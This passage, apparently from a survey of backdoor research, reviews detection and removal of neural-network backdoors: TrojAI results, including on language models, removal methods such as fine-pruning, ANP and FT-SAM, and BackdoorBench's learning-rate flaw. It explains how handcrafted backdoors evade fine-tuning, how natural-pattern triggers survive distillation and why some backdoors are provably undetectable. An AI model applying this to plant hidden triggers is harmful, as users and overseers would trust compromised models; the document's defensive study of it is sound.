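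The testers then checked whether clean traffic-sign classifiers had weaknesses as strong as a planted trigger. They optimised small patches, covering 5% to 15% of the sign, to make each network give a wrong answer. In backdoored networks, this search sometimes rediscovered the planted trigger. Apart from those cases, clean and backdoored networks were about equally vulnerable. No other patch had an ASR above 80%, whereas the planted triggers worked almost every time.

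A defender could therefore reject most natural triggers in this setting by requiring a very high ASR. This would work less well for object detectors, where natural patches can exceed 50% ASR and reconstructions of real triggers often reach only 50% to 70%. For this reason, ODSCAN also uses the network's confidence.

Ex-Ray, another TrojAI method, compares a suspected trigger with the normal differences between two classes. It finds the smallest set of neurons for which swapping values between images of the two classes also swaps the predictions. If the trigger acts mainly through the same neurons, Ex-Ray treats it as natural. Adding this check improved the accuracy of Neural Cleanse by 25%.

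### Overfitted detectors

Detectors that scored well in one TrojAI round didn't always do well in another. The testers ran detectors from the second, third and fourth rounds, which all used image classification, on the models from all three rounds. One team's detectors did well in the third round but poorly on models from the second and fourth. Another team's detectors improved over time, and some of its fourth-round entries also did well on second-round models and reasonably well on third-round ones.

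Some detectors also overfit the example networks that teams received for training. One team's early fourth-round entries were very accurate on those networks but poor on hidden ones. A later entry did worse on the examples but better on the hidden networks. Scores on a further set of unseen networks were similar to those on the hidden test set, so the testers found no sign that teams had tuned their detectors to the test set through repeated submissions.

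Combining detectors from different teams helped. In the third round, a combination of 17 detectors from three teams had a cross-entropy of 0.148 on unseen networks, while the best combination from a single team had 0.233. Cross-entropy penalises confident mistakes, so lower is better. Five well-chosen detectors did almost as well as all 17, at 0.149.

### Are stronger backdoors easier to find?

One TrojAI team approached this question mathematically. They treated the ordinary task and the backdoored task as two probability distributions over inputs and outputs, and argued that a backdoor is easier to detect when the distance d between them is larger. Their main result bounds this distance:

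(β/Z − (1 − Δ)/κ) · Pr(B) ≤ d ≤ (β/Z) · Pr(B), provided that κβ ≥ 1

B is the set of inputs on which the trigger works, and Pr(B) is how common they are. β describes how much weight the backdoored task gives to triggered inputs, relative to how common the originals are. κ is how much rarer those inputs become in ordinary data once they carry the trigger, and Δ is how much the two tasks' outputs differ on them. Z makes the probabilities add up to 1.

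If the trigger almost never occurs naturally, κ is very large and both bounds are close to βPr(B) ÷ (1 + βPr(B)). With β = 0.1 and ten equally common classes, a trigger that works on nine classes gives a distance of about 0.08, and one that works on a single class gives about 0.01. In this model, selective backdoors are harder to find. Backdoors that respond only to the exact trigger are also harder to find, because tolerating variations adds inputs to B. The team's analysis contains no detection rates to test these predictions.

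TrojAI's testers measured the effect of attack success rate (ASR) by running detectors built for strong backdoors on models whose backdoors had been too weak for the competition. For question-answering models, they scored backdoor strength from 0 to 1 by how well the output matched the attacker's answer. The competition required a score above 0.75, while most of the weak backdoors scored between 0.1 and 0.4. The median fall in AUROC was less than 0.05, so these detectors found weak backdoors almost as well as strong ones.

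For the language models of April 2024, by contrast, four detectors that had scored perfectly on backdoors with an ASR above 95% gave mixed results on weaker ones, and the worst did little better than chance. The test used only 12 models, but the results are consistent with Riaz and Yu's finding that several detection signals weaken as ASR falls.

Strength can also be confused with other features of an attack. The linear probes worked better on backdoors with a higher ASR (a correlation of about 0.8), but much of this came from where the attacker's text appeared. The correlation was 0.48 among backdoors that produced the text immediately after the trigger and −0.20 among the others.

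Tests on object-detection networks gave contradictory results. The testers compared the accuracy of backdoor detection with the networks' precision on triggered images, a measure of how well the backdoor works. In the August 2022 round, detection accuracy was 88% for networks with higher precision and 75% for the rest. In February 2023, it was 72% for networks with higher precision and 91% for the rest. The two rounds measured precision on different kinds of test data and involved different backdoor detectors, so neither result establishes a general rule.

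### A proof that some backdoors are undetectable

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) proves two results under standard cryptographic assumptions. The first is that a dishonest trainer can use a digital signature scheme to add a backdoor to any model, so that only someone with the secret key can make inputs that activate it. If the scheme is secure, no efficient test that only feeds the model inputs and reads its outputs can distinguish the backdoored model from the original, though inspecting the model itself might still reveal the backdoor. The second result covers a defender who can also see the weights and the training data, but it holds only for certain methods that learn from randomly generated features, not for deep networks that learn their own. The attacker in this case follows the prescribed training procedure on the prescribed data and tampers only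 with the random numbers. Both results require an attacker who controls at least part of the training process, so neither shows that a backdoor is undetectable when the attacker can only contribute poisoned examples.

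## Removing a backdoor from a trained model

A defender can try to remove a backdoor without first confirming that the model has one. Most removal methods need only the finished model and a small set of clean images, so a cautious buyer could apply one to every model they download. The repaired model should give triggered images their true labels and leave its other answers unchanged. This is difficult because the defender has no triggered images, so they have to change how the model responds to something their data doesn't contain.

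### Fine-tuning, and the weights it leaves alone

The simplest method is fine-tuning, in which the defender continues ordinary training on clean images for a few epochs. Training on clean images doesn't reinforce the link between the trigger and the target class, so the link should fade as the weights change.

Often it doesn't fade, and the way networks learn explains why. Take a weight w that carries the activation a of one neuron to another neuron, whose total input is z. The gradient, which determines how far training moves the weight, is:

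∂ℓ/∂w = a · ∂ℓ/∂z

If the first neuron fires only when the trigger is present, then a = 0 for every clean image. The gradient, a · ∂ℓ/∂z, is therefore zero, and fine-tuning on clean images doesn't change the weight except through any weight decay. For example, if the neuron has an activation of 5 on triggered images and feeds the target class through a weight of 2, it adds 10 to the target's score both before and after fine-tuning. The other factor, ∂ℓ/∂z, is also small when the network already classifies the clean images well.

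Separation from the main task can protect a backdoor from fine-tuning, but other backdoors persist because they share neurons with the main task. Clean images produce gradients on the shared weights, but these push the weights towards values that suit the main task, which may also suit the backdoor. Removing the shared neurons would damage ordinary classification.

*Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2024) describes two earlier studies in which plain fine-tuning was largely ineffective. In one, fine-tuning hardly changed the sizes of the weights. That study proposed FT-SAM, which forces larger changes. At each step, it finds the small change to the weights that would most increase the loss on clean images, then updates the network to keep the loss low even after that change. Larger weights get larger changes, because neurons with large weights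 tended to respond more to the trigger.

### Pruning

Fine-pruning, introduced in 2018, targets the neurons that fine-tuning misses. The defender runs clean images through the network and records the average activation of each filter in the last convolutional layer. They remove the least active filters one by one until accuracy on a separate set of clean images falls below a chosen limit, then fine-tune the network to recover some of the lost accuracy. This should work if the backdoor uses separate filters that are mostly inactive on clean images. It is less suited to backdoors that also depend on the object in the image, which may help explain its erratic results against attacks with several target classes.

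Adversarial neuron pruning (ANP) looks for neurons that are sensitive rather than quiet. The defender searches for small changes to the weights that make the network misclassify clean images. In a backdoored network, many of the resulting errors go to the target class, which suggests that the changes partly activate the backdoor without its trigger. The defender then learns a mask m, with a value between 0 and 1 for each filter, that keeps the loss low with and without such changes. Leaving out the bias terms, the objective is:

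min<sub>m</sub> [λ L(m ⊙ w) + (1 − λ) max<sub>|ξ| ≤ ε</sub> L((m + ξ) ⊙ w)]

L is the loss on clean images, w the weights, ξ the harmful change, ε its maximum size and λ the balance between the two terms. The two searches alternate, and at the end the defender removes the filters with the lowest mask values. Dunnett and colleagues describe a later study in which ANP stopped working on CIFAR-10 with fewer than 100 clean images.

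The results below include two other pruning methods, CLP and RNP. CLP needs no data. It uses the weights to estimate how strongly each filter can amplify a change in its input, and removes the filters with unusually high values. RNP first raises the network's loss on clean images to erase the main task, on the theory that the backdoor will remain. It then finds which filters must be switched off for this altered network to recover its accuracy, and removes those filters from the original network.

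All these methods assume that some filters belong mainly to the backdoor. CLP's designers tested this by measuring trigger-activated change, the difference in a filter's activation when the trigger is added to an image. Most filters responded to the trigger at least slightly, and they did not fall into two distinct groups. Dunnett and colleagues conclude that pruning may not be the best strategy.

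### Attention distillation

Neural attention distillation (NAD) uses two copies of the suspect network. The defender fine-tunes one copy on clean images to make a teacher, and leaves the other unchanged as the student. The student then trains on the same images with two goals, to classify them correctly and to match the teacher's attention maps. An attention map shows where in the image a layer is most active:

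A<sub>l</sub>(x) = Σ<sub>i</sub> |a<sub>l,i</sub>(x)|<sup>p</sup>

Here a<sub>l,i</sub>(x) is the activation map of channel i in layer l, and p is greater than 1, so strong activations count for more. The extra loss is the distance between the two networks' maps, after scaling each to the same overall magnitude. Matching the maps should pull the student's intermediate layers away from the backdoor, whereas ordinary fine-tuning corrects only the final answer.

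Reese and colleagues estimate that the method needs clean data equal to about 5% of the training set. Its weak point is that if fine-tuning didn't remove the backdoor from the teacher, the student learns from a model that still has it.

### Unlearning a reconstructed trigger

A defender can also supply the missing gradient. Trigger inversion, the search that Neural Cleanse uses for detection, gives an approximate trigger. The defender adds it to clean images, keeps their true labels and fine-tunes the network on both versions:

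min<sub>θ</sub> Σ<sub>i</sub> [λ ℓ(f<sub>θ</sub>(x<sub>i</sub>), y<sub>i</sub>) + (1 − λ) ℓ(f<sub>θ</sub>(T̂(x<sub>i</sub>)), y<sub>i</sub>)]

T̂(x) is the image x with the reconstructed trigger added. If T̂ activates the same neurons as the real trigger, those neurons' activations are no longer zero during training, and the second term pushes their weights away from the target class. Alternatively, the defender can prune the neurons that respond most to T̂.

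The defender uses the clean images twice, first in the search for the trigger and then in the fine-tuning. The result depends on the quality of the reconstructed trigger, which is often poor for warps and other triggers that are not patches. Some methods also require the defender to know the target class and the trigger's rough size and position, so Dunnett and colleagues left them out of their experiments.

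A related method, SAU, fine-tunes the network without a separate reconstruction step. During fine-tuning, it repeatedly searches for small image changes that cause the original network and the current one to make the same mistake, and trains the current network not to make it. Looking for shared mistakes helps separate trigger-like changes from those that exploit the ordinary weaknesses of any network.

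### Sixteen methods compared

Dunnett and colleagues tested 16 removal methods on eight attacks, three datasets, four network designs and three poisoning rates. They gave the defender 2, 10 or 100 clean images per class and repeated each test with ten random selections, for a total of 122,236 experiments.

Newer methods were mostly no better than the oldest ones. No pruning method had better median results than fine-pruning, and many had a low median ASR but failed in some cases. Of the more elaborate fine-tuning methods, only FT-SAM and SAU clearly beat plain fine-tuning. Their median ASR was lower and their results varied less, but they somewhat reduced clean accuracy.

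Results depended heavily on the setting:

- With fewer clean images, the fine-tuning methods lost more clean accuracy, while most pruning methods changed little.
- Blended images and a faint pattern that differs from image to image were the hardest triggers to remove. Results for the simple BadNets patch varied widely, which surprised the researchers.
- ANP left a higher ASR on MobileNet, a compact network, than on the other designs.
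- Several methods, including FT-SAM and SAU, did worse on datasets with more classes.
- The poisoning rate made little difference to most methods, contrary to what Wu and colleagues found in *BackdoorBench*. FT-SAM was an exception.

The study also measured whether triggered images got their true labels back:

recovery difference ratio = (clean accuracy before removal − accuracy on triggered images after removal) ÷ clean accuracy before removal

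If a network had a clean accuracy of 90% and classifies 63% of triggered images correctly after removal, the ratio is (90 − 63) / 90 = 0.3, where zero is ideal. Even FT-SAM and SAU varied considerably on this measure. SAU was the only surveyed method whose developers had measured recovery themselves.

In practice, the defender can measure clean accuracy but not ASR or recovery, because measuring those requires the real trigger. The defender therefore can't tell whether the method worked, or adjust its settings until it does. Most of the methods have settings that need tuning, and values that work against one attack may fail against another.

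### Reconstructing the trigger's effect inside the network

A method from November 2025, described in *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation*, doesn't try to recover the trigger itself. It estimates what the trigger does to the network's features just before the final layer. For each class k, it finds the shortest vector s that moves every clean image into that class when added to the image's features:

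minimise ½‖s‖² subject to (w<sub>k</sub> − w<sub>j</sub>) · (r<sub>i</sub> + s) ≥ 0 for every clean image i and every class j ≠ k

Here r<sub>i</sub> is the feature list of image i, and w<sub>k</sub> and w<sub>j</sub> are the final layer's weights for classes k and j. This problem is convex, so a standard solver finds the best answer, whereas Neural Cleanse can get stuck on a poor one.

A backdoor pulls the target class's boundary closer to the clean images, so the target should need an unusually short vector. The method measures how many standard deviations each vector's length lies from the average. On CIFAR-10, the target class scored between −2.35 and −2.92 for all six attacks tested, and the next lowest class never scored below −0.55. The lowest class in a clean network scored −1.48. (With ten classes, −3 is the lowest possible score.)

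The alarm threshold was −2 for CIFAR-10 and GTSRB but −3.5 for Tiny-ImageNet, where the lowest class in a clean network scored −2.45. Using the −2 threshold there would have caused a false alarm. The test is also designed to find a single outlier, so a backdoor with many target classes might go undetected.

After identifying the target class t, the method fine-tunes the network to predict each image's true label from both its ordinary features r<sub>i</sub> and the shifted features r<sub>i</sub> + s<sub>t</sub>, which stand in for those of a triggered image. In the experiments, the defender had 5% of the training data. On CIFAR-10 this is 250 images per class, more than in any of Dunnett and colleagues' tests.

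The table compares the method with six of the eight older ones in the study. The figures are averages over six all-to-one attacks on ResNet-18, with 10% of the training data poisoned:

| Method | CIFAR-10: ASR | CIFAR-10: clean accuracy | GTSRB: ASR | GTSRB: clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.7% | 93.7% | 99.0% | 94.2% |
| Fine-pruning | 19.6% | 93.5% | 65.4% | 94.8% |
| ANP | 49.3% | 89.9% | 59.4% | 84.2% |
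| CLP | 29.3% | 75.7% | 52.0% | 80.8% |
| RNP | 62.7% | 93.6% | 14.5% | 87.6% |
| FT-SAM | 2.0% | 92.9% | 34.1% | 94.6% |
| SAU | 1.1% | 90.0% | 0.1% | 92.9% |
| New method | 2.4% | 92.2% | 2.4% | 93.9% |

The paper describes the new method as consistently superior, which overstates its results. Its main measure combines the fall in ASR with any loss of clean accuracy:

score = (1 + fall in ASR − fall in clean accuracy) ÷ 2

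A method that changes nothing scores 50%. The new method scored 97.9% on CIFAR-10, behind FT-SAM at 98.4%, and 98.0% on GTSRB, behind SAU at 98.6%. It had the best score on Tiny-ImageNet, at 98.1%, and the paper reports that it also beat the others on a larger network, ResNet-50. Its main advantage is that it did well on all three datasets. It did worst against the BadNets patch on CIFAR-10, where the ASR was still 10.9% after the defence.

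The averages combine near-total failures with large reductions in ASR. On CIFAR-10, fine-pruning left the BadNets patch with an ASR of 100% but cut the ASR of the other five attacks to 14% or less. The blended-image attack's ASR after fine-pruning was 14% on CIFAR-10, 98% on GTSRB and 0.4% on Tiny-ImageNet. CLP's average on CIFAR-10 includes a WaNet network with a clean accuracy of 10% and an ASR of 100% after pruning, so the network apparently gave every image the target label.

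### Backdoors edited in by hand

In *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2021), the attacker takes neurons that a trained network hardly needs for its main task and edits their weights so that they respond to the trigger and raise the target class's score. The attacker also keeps these neurons inactive on clean images so that fine-tuning produces almost no gradient to change the edited weights.

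The researchers fine-tuned hand-edited and ordinary poisoned networks for five epochs on the whole test set. In 12 comparisons across several datasets and triggers, the hand-edited backdoor had the higher attack success rate (ASR) nine times, tied twice and lost once (92% against 96%). Its largest advantage was 6 percentage points, for a checkerboard trigger on CIFAR-10, where the poisoned backdoor's ASR fell from 98% to 82% and the hand-edited one's fell from 97% to 88%. The average advantage was only 2 points, mainly because most of the poisoned backdoors also survived fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, ATTEQ-NN's advantage over an earlier attack was usually much larger.

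When hand-editing the backdoors, the attacker avoided convolutional filters with low activations on clean images, since these ought to be easy to prune. After fine-pruning, the hand-edited backdoors had an attack success rate (ASR) 9 to 27 percentage points higher than the poisoned ones on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, but 5 to 17 points lower on CIFAR-10. Fine-pruning removed neither kind of backdoor, and every ASR was still at least 69%.

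The paper argues that no automatic method will ever remove every hand-edited backdoor, just as no program can find all malicious code. It suggests that outside trainers should supply a cryptographic proof that they carried out the agreed training. Such proofs were not yet practical for large networks when the paper appeared.

### Backdoors that survive distillation

Knowledge distillation is a more drastic remedy than fine-tuning. The defender trains a new network, the student, to imitate the suspect network's outputs on clean images, then discards the suspect network. The clean images don't contain the trigger, so the student isn't trained to copy the suspect network's response to it.

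Distillation works well against ordinary triggers. In ImageNet experiments for *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) distilled networks with four well-known backdoors. Each backdoor had an attack success rate of at least 96% in the original network and less than 1% in the student network.

Their own attack survives because its trigger is a pattern that already occurs in ordinary photographs. The attacker, who controls the original network's training, finds a common pattern and changes the labels of the 3% to 5% of images that come closest to it. The images themselves stay unaltered. To activate the backdoor later, the attacker gives another image the same pattern. One version uses a small patch of the image, and the other uses its coarse, low-frequency structure. Clean images contain near-matches to both, so the suspect network reveals its backdoor to the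 student during distillation:

| Attack | ASR in ResNet-50, then in its ResNet-18 student | ASR in ResNet-18, then in its half-width student |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 99.1%, then 0.1% | 99.0%, then 0.1% |
| WaNet warp | 100.0%, then 0.1% | 98.3%, then 0.6% |
| Natural patch | 100.0%, then 96.2% | 99.9%, then 94.8% |
| Natural low-frequency pattern | 100%, then 96.7% | 100%, then 99.0% |

The paper reports that the attack success rate (ASR) stays above 96% after distillation, but one of the four results was slightly below that. Student models with quite different designs, including a small transformer, had an ASR of 85% to 96%.

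To test the explanation, Lee and colleagues found the channels that contributed most to the target's score on triggered images. They then measured those channels' contributions on 20,000 clean images and ranked each against ordinary channels on a scale from 0 to 100. For the top eight channels, the average rank in the original network was 52 and 56 for the two natural patterns, and at most 22 for the four older attacks. So the new backdoors seem to use features that ordinary images activate. The evidence is weaker for the top four channels, where the low-frequency version ranked 28 and the blended-image attack 21.

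The distillation data also affects whether the backdoor survives. It survived when the student learned from a different photograph collection or from computer-generated images. With a 50-class subset of ImageNet, the ASR was at least 94.7% if the subset included the target class and zero if it didn't. The zero is weak support for the explanation, because a student that never sees a class has little reason to predict it. The student also trained on the true labels. Giving these more weight cut the ASR of the patch version from 95% to 53%, but that of the low-frequency version only from 99% to 95%.

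Lee and colleagues applied five other removal methods to both versions of the attack in two networks, using 1% of the data where a method needed any. The ASR stayed above 95% in 12 of the 20 tests and fell below 50% in six. CLP reduced the ASR of the patch version to zero in both networks but hardly affected that of the low-frequency version. The accuracy figures need some caution because one network scored 78.4% after CLP, higher than the 76.7% of a clean network, and pruning alone should not produce such a gain.

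### TrojAI's fidelity score

A removal method can cut the ASR to zero by ruining the network. To account for this, TrojAI's testers used a score called fidelity:

fidelity = ((ASR before − ASR after) ÷ ASR before) × (accuracy after ÷ accuracy before)

Fidelity is the share of the backdoor's success that the method removed, multiplied by the share of ordinary accuracy that it kept. If removal lowers the attack success rate (ASR) from 90% to 30% and clean accuracy from 80% to 76%, fidelity is (60 ÷ 90) × (76 ÷ 80), or 0.63. A method that eliminated the backdoor but cut accuracy to 20% would score only 0.25. For a clean model, the testers set the first factor to 1, so only the loss of accuracy counts.

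Some results on image classifiers were good. In a 2024 round, a simple pruning method had a fidelity of 0.52 and left an ASR of 24%. The best method that Reese and colleagues describe left an ASR of 7%, and they give its fidelity as 0.94 in one place and 0.97 in another. It leaves the weights unrepaired and uses a second network to compare each incoming image's activations with those for 300 reference images and correct them if necessary. The defender must train this second network on other models already known to be clean or backdoored, of which there were 288 here. In a separate test, the ASR was 18% with suitable reference images and 29% with images from a different domain.

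Reese and colleagues also single out two methods that do change the weights. Selective amnesia trains the network on randomly labelled clean images until it loses both the main task and the backdoor, then restores the main task with a small set of correct labels. The second method replaces the final layer with a fixed, symmetrical one and fine-tunes everything before it. Reese and colleagues call both promising but give no fidelity scores for them.

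Language models proved much harder. The testers replaced clean accuracy with the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge with four options per question. These are four of the seven entries on the leaderboard from late 2024:

| Entry | ASR after removal | MMLU score after removal | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest fidelity | 66.3% | 57.8% | 0.520 |
| Second highest | 58.6% | 52.3% | 0.507 |
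| Entry labelled as an example | 76.1% | 59.1% | 0.455 |
| Lowest ASR | 40.5% | 25.1% | 0.298 |

The winning entry left about two-thirds of the attacks working. The entry with the lowest ASR reduced the models to guessing on MMLU.

Even the winning score of 0.52 overstates how well the method removed backdoors. With an average ASR of 66.3% remaining, the score's first factor can't average more than 0.34 across the backdoored models. Unless removal greatly improved the models' MMLU scores, the rest of the 0.52 must have come from clean models, which score close to 1 if the method doesn't change them.

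Reese and colleagues conclude that completely removing a backdoor is still an unsolved problem. The methods they tested can reduce the threat, but none can guarantee that the backdoor is gone. A low attack success rate would not prove it either, because Min and colleagues found that brief retraining can bring a backdoor back.

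## How learning-rate schedules and test design change the measured results

Researchers measure how far each removal method lowers the attack success rate (ASR) and clean accuracy. Both changes depend on the network's state before removal, which depends on how the attacker trained it. In the BackdoorBench benchmark, the networks for three attacks are trained on a schedule that leaves them less accurate than the others, and this has made some removal methods look better than they are.

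### Why the learning rate falls during training

Each training update moves the network's weights w a small distance in the direction that should lower the loss:

w ← w − ηg

Here g is the gradient and η is the learning rate, which sets the step size. Because g comes from a small batch of images, its direction varies between updates. With a high learning rate, the weights quickly reach a region of low loss but then keep jumping around in it. Learning-rate decay shrinks the steps later in training so the weights can settle.

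A model with a single weight shows the effect. Suppose the loss is ½hw², which is lowest at w = 0, and each batch adds a random error with variance σ² to the gradient. At a constant learning rate, the average loss stays above its minimum by:

excess loss = ησ² ÷ (2(2 − ηh)), or about ησ² ÷ 4 when ηh is small

Cutting the learning rate to a tenth removes about 90% of this excess. Starting at the lower rate would also avoid it, but training would take much longer. Real networks are far more complicated, but they also tend to end up less accurate if the rate never falls.

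Two schedules are common. Step decay multiplies the rate by a fixed factor, often 0.1, at chosen epochs called milestones. Cosine decay lowers it smoothly:

η<sub>e</sub> = ½η<sub>0</sub>(1 + cos(πe/E))

Here η<sub>0</sub> is the starting rate, e the current epoch and E the total number of epochs. The rate falls to half its starting value midway through training and to about 2% of that value nine-tenths of the way through.

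### Three attacks whose decay never came

*TARE* (Xu, Xu and Zhu, 2026) traced the problem to a few lines in BackdoorBench's configuration files. Twelve of its sixteen attacks use cosine decay over 100 epochs. WaNet, BPP (which reduces the number of colours in an image) and Input-Aware (which generates a different trigger for each image) use step decay with a first milestone at epoch 100. The original code for these three attacks trained for 600 to 1,000 epochs, so the rate fell early in the run. BackdoorBench shortened the run to 100 epochs but kept the milestones, so training ends before the first decay.

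In *Supplementary Material of "BackdoorBench"* (2022), the benchmark's developers, Wu, Chen and colleagues, list the milestones for WaNet and Input-Aware and exempt attacks that control training from the cosine default. But none of the 48 defence papers that Xu and colleagues read in full mentions that the three attacks' networks are undertrained.

On the public leaderboard, these three attacks have the lowest clean accuracy in 30 of 31 comparisons on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 at poisoning rates up to 5%. On PreAct-ResNet18, the benchmark's usual network, their clean accuracy is on average 2.1 percentage points lower than that of the other attacks on CIFAR-10 and 6.3 points lower on CIFAR-100. Fine-tuning such a network often raises its clean accuracy. The benchmark then reports a negative loss of accuracy for the defence, because it subtracts clean accuracy after the defence from clean accuracy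 before it.

### The tare and the two-by-two test

To measure what a defence does when there is no backdoor to remove, Xu and colleagues apply it to a never-poisoned twin. This is a network with the same design, training data, schedule and random seed as the backdoored one. (The seed fixes random choices such as the starting weights.)

tare = twin's clean accuracy before the defence − twin's clean accuracy after it

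The term "tare" comes from the weight of an empty container, which a shopkeeper subtracts from the reading on the scale. A positive tare means the defence makes even a clean network less accurate.

Most of the "never-poisoned" twins had ten poisoned images among their 50,000, because BackdoorBench does not allow an attack with none. The researchers accepted a twin only if its ASR was below 5%. When they bypassed BackdoorBench's restriction and trained entirely clean twins, the tare changed by at most 0.35 points.

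They then swapped the schedules of two attacks on CIFAR-10. They gave WaNet the cosine decay that BadNets normally uses, and gave BadNets the step schedule whose first milestone never comes. They trained 11 twins for each of the four combinations and applied fine-tuning, fine-pruning and neural attention distillation (NAD), using 5% of the training data. These are the average tares, in percentage points:

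| Attack and schedule | Twin's accuracy before defence | Fine-tuning | Fine-pruning | NAD | Average tare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WaNet, no decay (original) | 91.50% | −1.99 | −1.68 | −1.85 | −1.84 |
| WaNet, cosine decay | 94.18% | +0.51 | +0.86 | +0.99 | +0.78 |
| BadNets, cosine decay (original) | 93.71% | +0.13 | +1.05 | +0.33 | +0.50 |
| BadNets, no decay | 91.09% | −2.29 | −1.95 | −2.00 | −2.08 |

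The sign of the tare followed the schedule in 131 of the 132 individual results, whichever attack the twin came from. Xu and colleagues predicted both reversals in a dated file before running the swapped versions. But they already knew the results for the original schedules, and kept the file themselves instead of using a public registry.

The reversal also appeared with a different network design, VGG19-BN, and with BPP, where the average tare went from −2.01 to +0.87. On CIFAR-100, decay raised the accuracy of the WaNet twin by 6.0 points, more than twice as much as on CIFAR-10. Input-Aware could not be tested this way because even ten poisoned images gave its twins an ASR of 17% to 46%.

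Supplying the missing learning-rate decay explains only about a quarter of the gain from fine-tuning. Over 100 epochs, fine-tuning raised the accuracy of the original WaNet twin by 2.0 points, of which 1.5 came in the first five epochs, when the learning rate had hardly fallen. Xu and colleagues attribute most of the gain to fine-tuning's other settings, which include batches twice as large as in the original training. Larger batches make the gradient less noisy, which should have a similar effect to a lower learning rate, but the researchers did not test batch size separately.

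In this setting, fine-tuning brings almost any twin to about the same accuracy. Across WaNet and BadNets with both schedules, average accuracy differed by 3.1 points before fine-tuning and by 0.2 points afterwards, when it was about 93.5%. The measured accuracy loss is therefore roughly the network's starting accuracy minus a level that the defence determines. This holds less well elsewhere. VGG19-BN twins fine-tuned from the two starting points ended 1.3 points apart, and I-BAU, a method that unlearns small image changes that fool the network, did not bring the twins to the same accuracy.

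### Why a negative cost is not evidence of harmless removal

A defence can also raise the accuracy of a network that has no backdoor, so a gain on a backdoored network may not come from removing the backdoor. With the original learning-rate schedule, the three defences raised clean accuracy by an average of 3.1 points on networks backdoored with WaNet and 1.8 points on matching networks without backdoors. With cosine decay, the gain on the backdoored networks shrank to 0.25 points, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

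Fine-tuning can also raise accuracy without removing the backdoor. Xu and colleagues repeated the test in another toolkit, BackdoorBox, cutting its WaNet training from 200 epochs to 100 so that the learning rate never decayed. Fine-tuning then raised the clean accuracy of the five backdoored networks by 8.2 points but left the ASR above 5% in all five.

Other causes of low starting accuracy have the same effect. When the researchers trained BadNets networks with full cosine decay but for only 30 epochs, fine-tuning raised the clean accuracy of the backdoored networks by 2.0 points. In another test, the clean-label attack SIG left its networks with a clean accuracy of only 84.6%, and fine-tuning raised it by 6.2 points.

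Subtracting the tare does not give the true accuracy loss from removing a backdoor either. On BadNets networks with cosine decay, fine-tuning lowered accuracy by 1.01 points, and subtracting the tare of 0.13 leaves 0.88. But the backdoored networks started 2.06 points below their twins and ended 2.94 points below them. Either 0.88 or 2.94 could be called the effect of poisoning, depending on how one treats the initial gap. In separate experiments, two ways of lowering the starting accuracy without a backdoor pushed the estimate in opposite directions. Xu and colleagues therefore report the tare beside the published accuracy loss without using it as a correction.

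Someone who receives an undertrained network still benefits from the gain in accuracy. But it is a mistake to credit that gain to removing the backdoor, or to compare it with results for attacks whose networks were fully trained.

BackdoorBench's overall rating hides the problem:

rating = ½[max(0, fall in ASR) − max(0, fall in clean accuracy) + 1]

A gain in clean accuracy counts as zero in the rating, so the rating doesn't show when a network has become more accurate. On the leaderboard, clean accuracy rose in 13 of 15 results for the three attacks without decay, and in none of 25 for healthy networks with decay. These counts are descriptive, because the researchers made them after seeing the data.

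Two of the 48 defence papers based a claim about accuracy mainly on the WaNet and Input-Aware attacks. One introduced TSBD, which resets suspicious weights and then fine-tunes the network. It reported that the defence raised average clean accuracy from 91.34% to 91.70%. Without those two attacks, the average falls from 91.46% to 91.21%. When Xu and colleagues ran TSBD on WaNet with the original schedule, backdoored networks gained 2.9 points of accuracy and their twins gained 1.1. With CGD, which picks out clean images and fine-tunes on them, the gains were 3.7 and 2.4 points. With cosine decay, both methods made the twins less accurate.

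The schedule matters less for ranking defences against a single attack, because every defence starts from the same networks. Training the WaNet networks with cosine decay changed the order of only 3 of the 28 pairs of defences, and none of those three differences was statistically clear on the original networks.

### What the schedule does to the backdoor itself

Xu and colleagues count a backdoor as installed if its ASR is at least 90% before any defence. WaNet's backdoor was installed in all 11 networks trained with decay, but in only 8 of the 11 trained without it. The other three had ASRs of 37%, 64% and 75%. Their clean accuracy was normal, so only a test with triggered images would have revealed the failure. Someone who trained a single WaNet network on the original schedule, and then tested defences on it, would have had about a one-in-four chance that the backdoor was not installed.

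The difference between 11 and 8 could be due to chance. If the schedule made no difference, all three failures would fall in the group without decay about 11% of the time. The evidence from CIFAR-100 is stronger, because WaNet was installed in all five networks with decay but in only one of the five without it.

Learning-rate decay seems to have made the BadNets backdoor easier to remove. Fine-tuning, fine-pruning and NAD reduced its ASR to 5% or less in 33 of 33 cases with decay but only 15 of 33 without. For WaNet networks with an installed backdoor, they did so in 33 of 33 cases with decay and 21 of 24 without. The researchers labelled the BadNets comparison as descriptive, and they had not predicted the difference in WaNet's installation rate either. The 33 cases are also not independent, because they come from three related methods applied to the same 11 networks.

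The paper does not explain why removal was harder without decay. One possibility is that fine-tuning disturbs the undecayed networks' weights less, because it restarts at a learning rate of 0.01, the rate they had trained at throughout. For the decayed networks, whose weights had settled, that rate is a sudden increase. This would fit the accuracy of the decayed WaNet twin, which fell by 1.0 point in the first five epochs of fine-tuning and then recovered about half of that loss.

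In these tests, which used a 10% poisoning rate, the same change of schedule made one backdoor more reliable and another less persistent. At 5%, the schedule affected accuracy before and after the defences in much the same way. At 1%, BadNets failed to install a backdoor in any of ten networks, so the removal tests were void. Xu and colleagues had made four predictions that covered both lower rates, and they count all four as failed.

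### What happens when there is no backdoor

Few researchers report what their defence does to a clean network. *The Last Line of Defense* (2025), a second study by Abad and colleagues, found this in a review of 183 papers on backdoor defences, almost all from nine leading security and AI conferences between 2018 and 2025. About 73% of the defences were tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10 and only about 20% on ImageNet. About 5% of the papers reported how long the defence takes to run.

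They then re-ran 15 defences (the abstract says 16) with five attacks, four network designs and three datasets: MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. The poisoning rates were 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 20%, with 0% as a control. In all, they ran more than 3,000 experiments, which took over 170 days of computing time.

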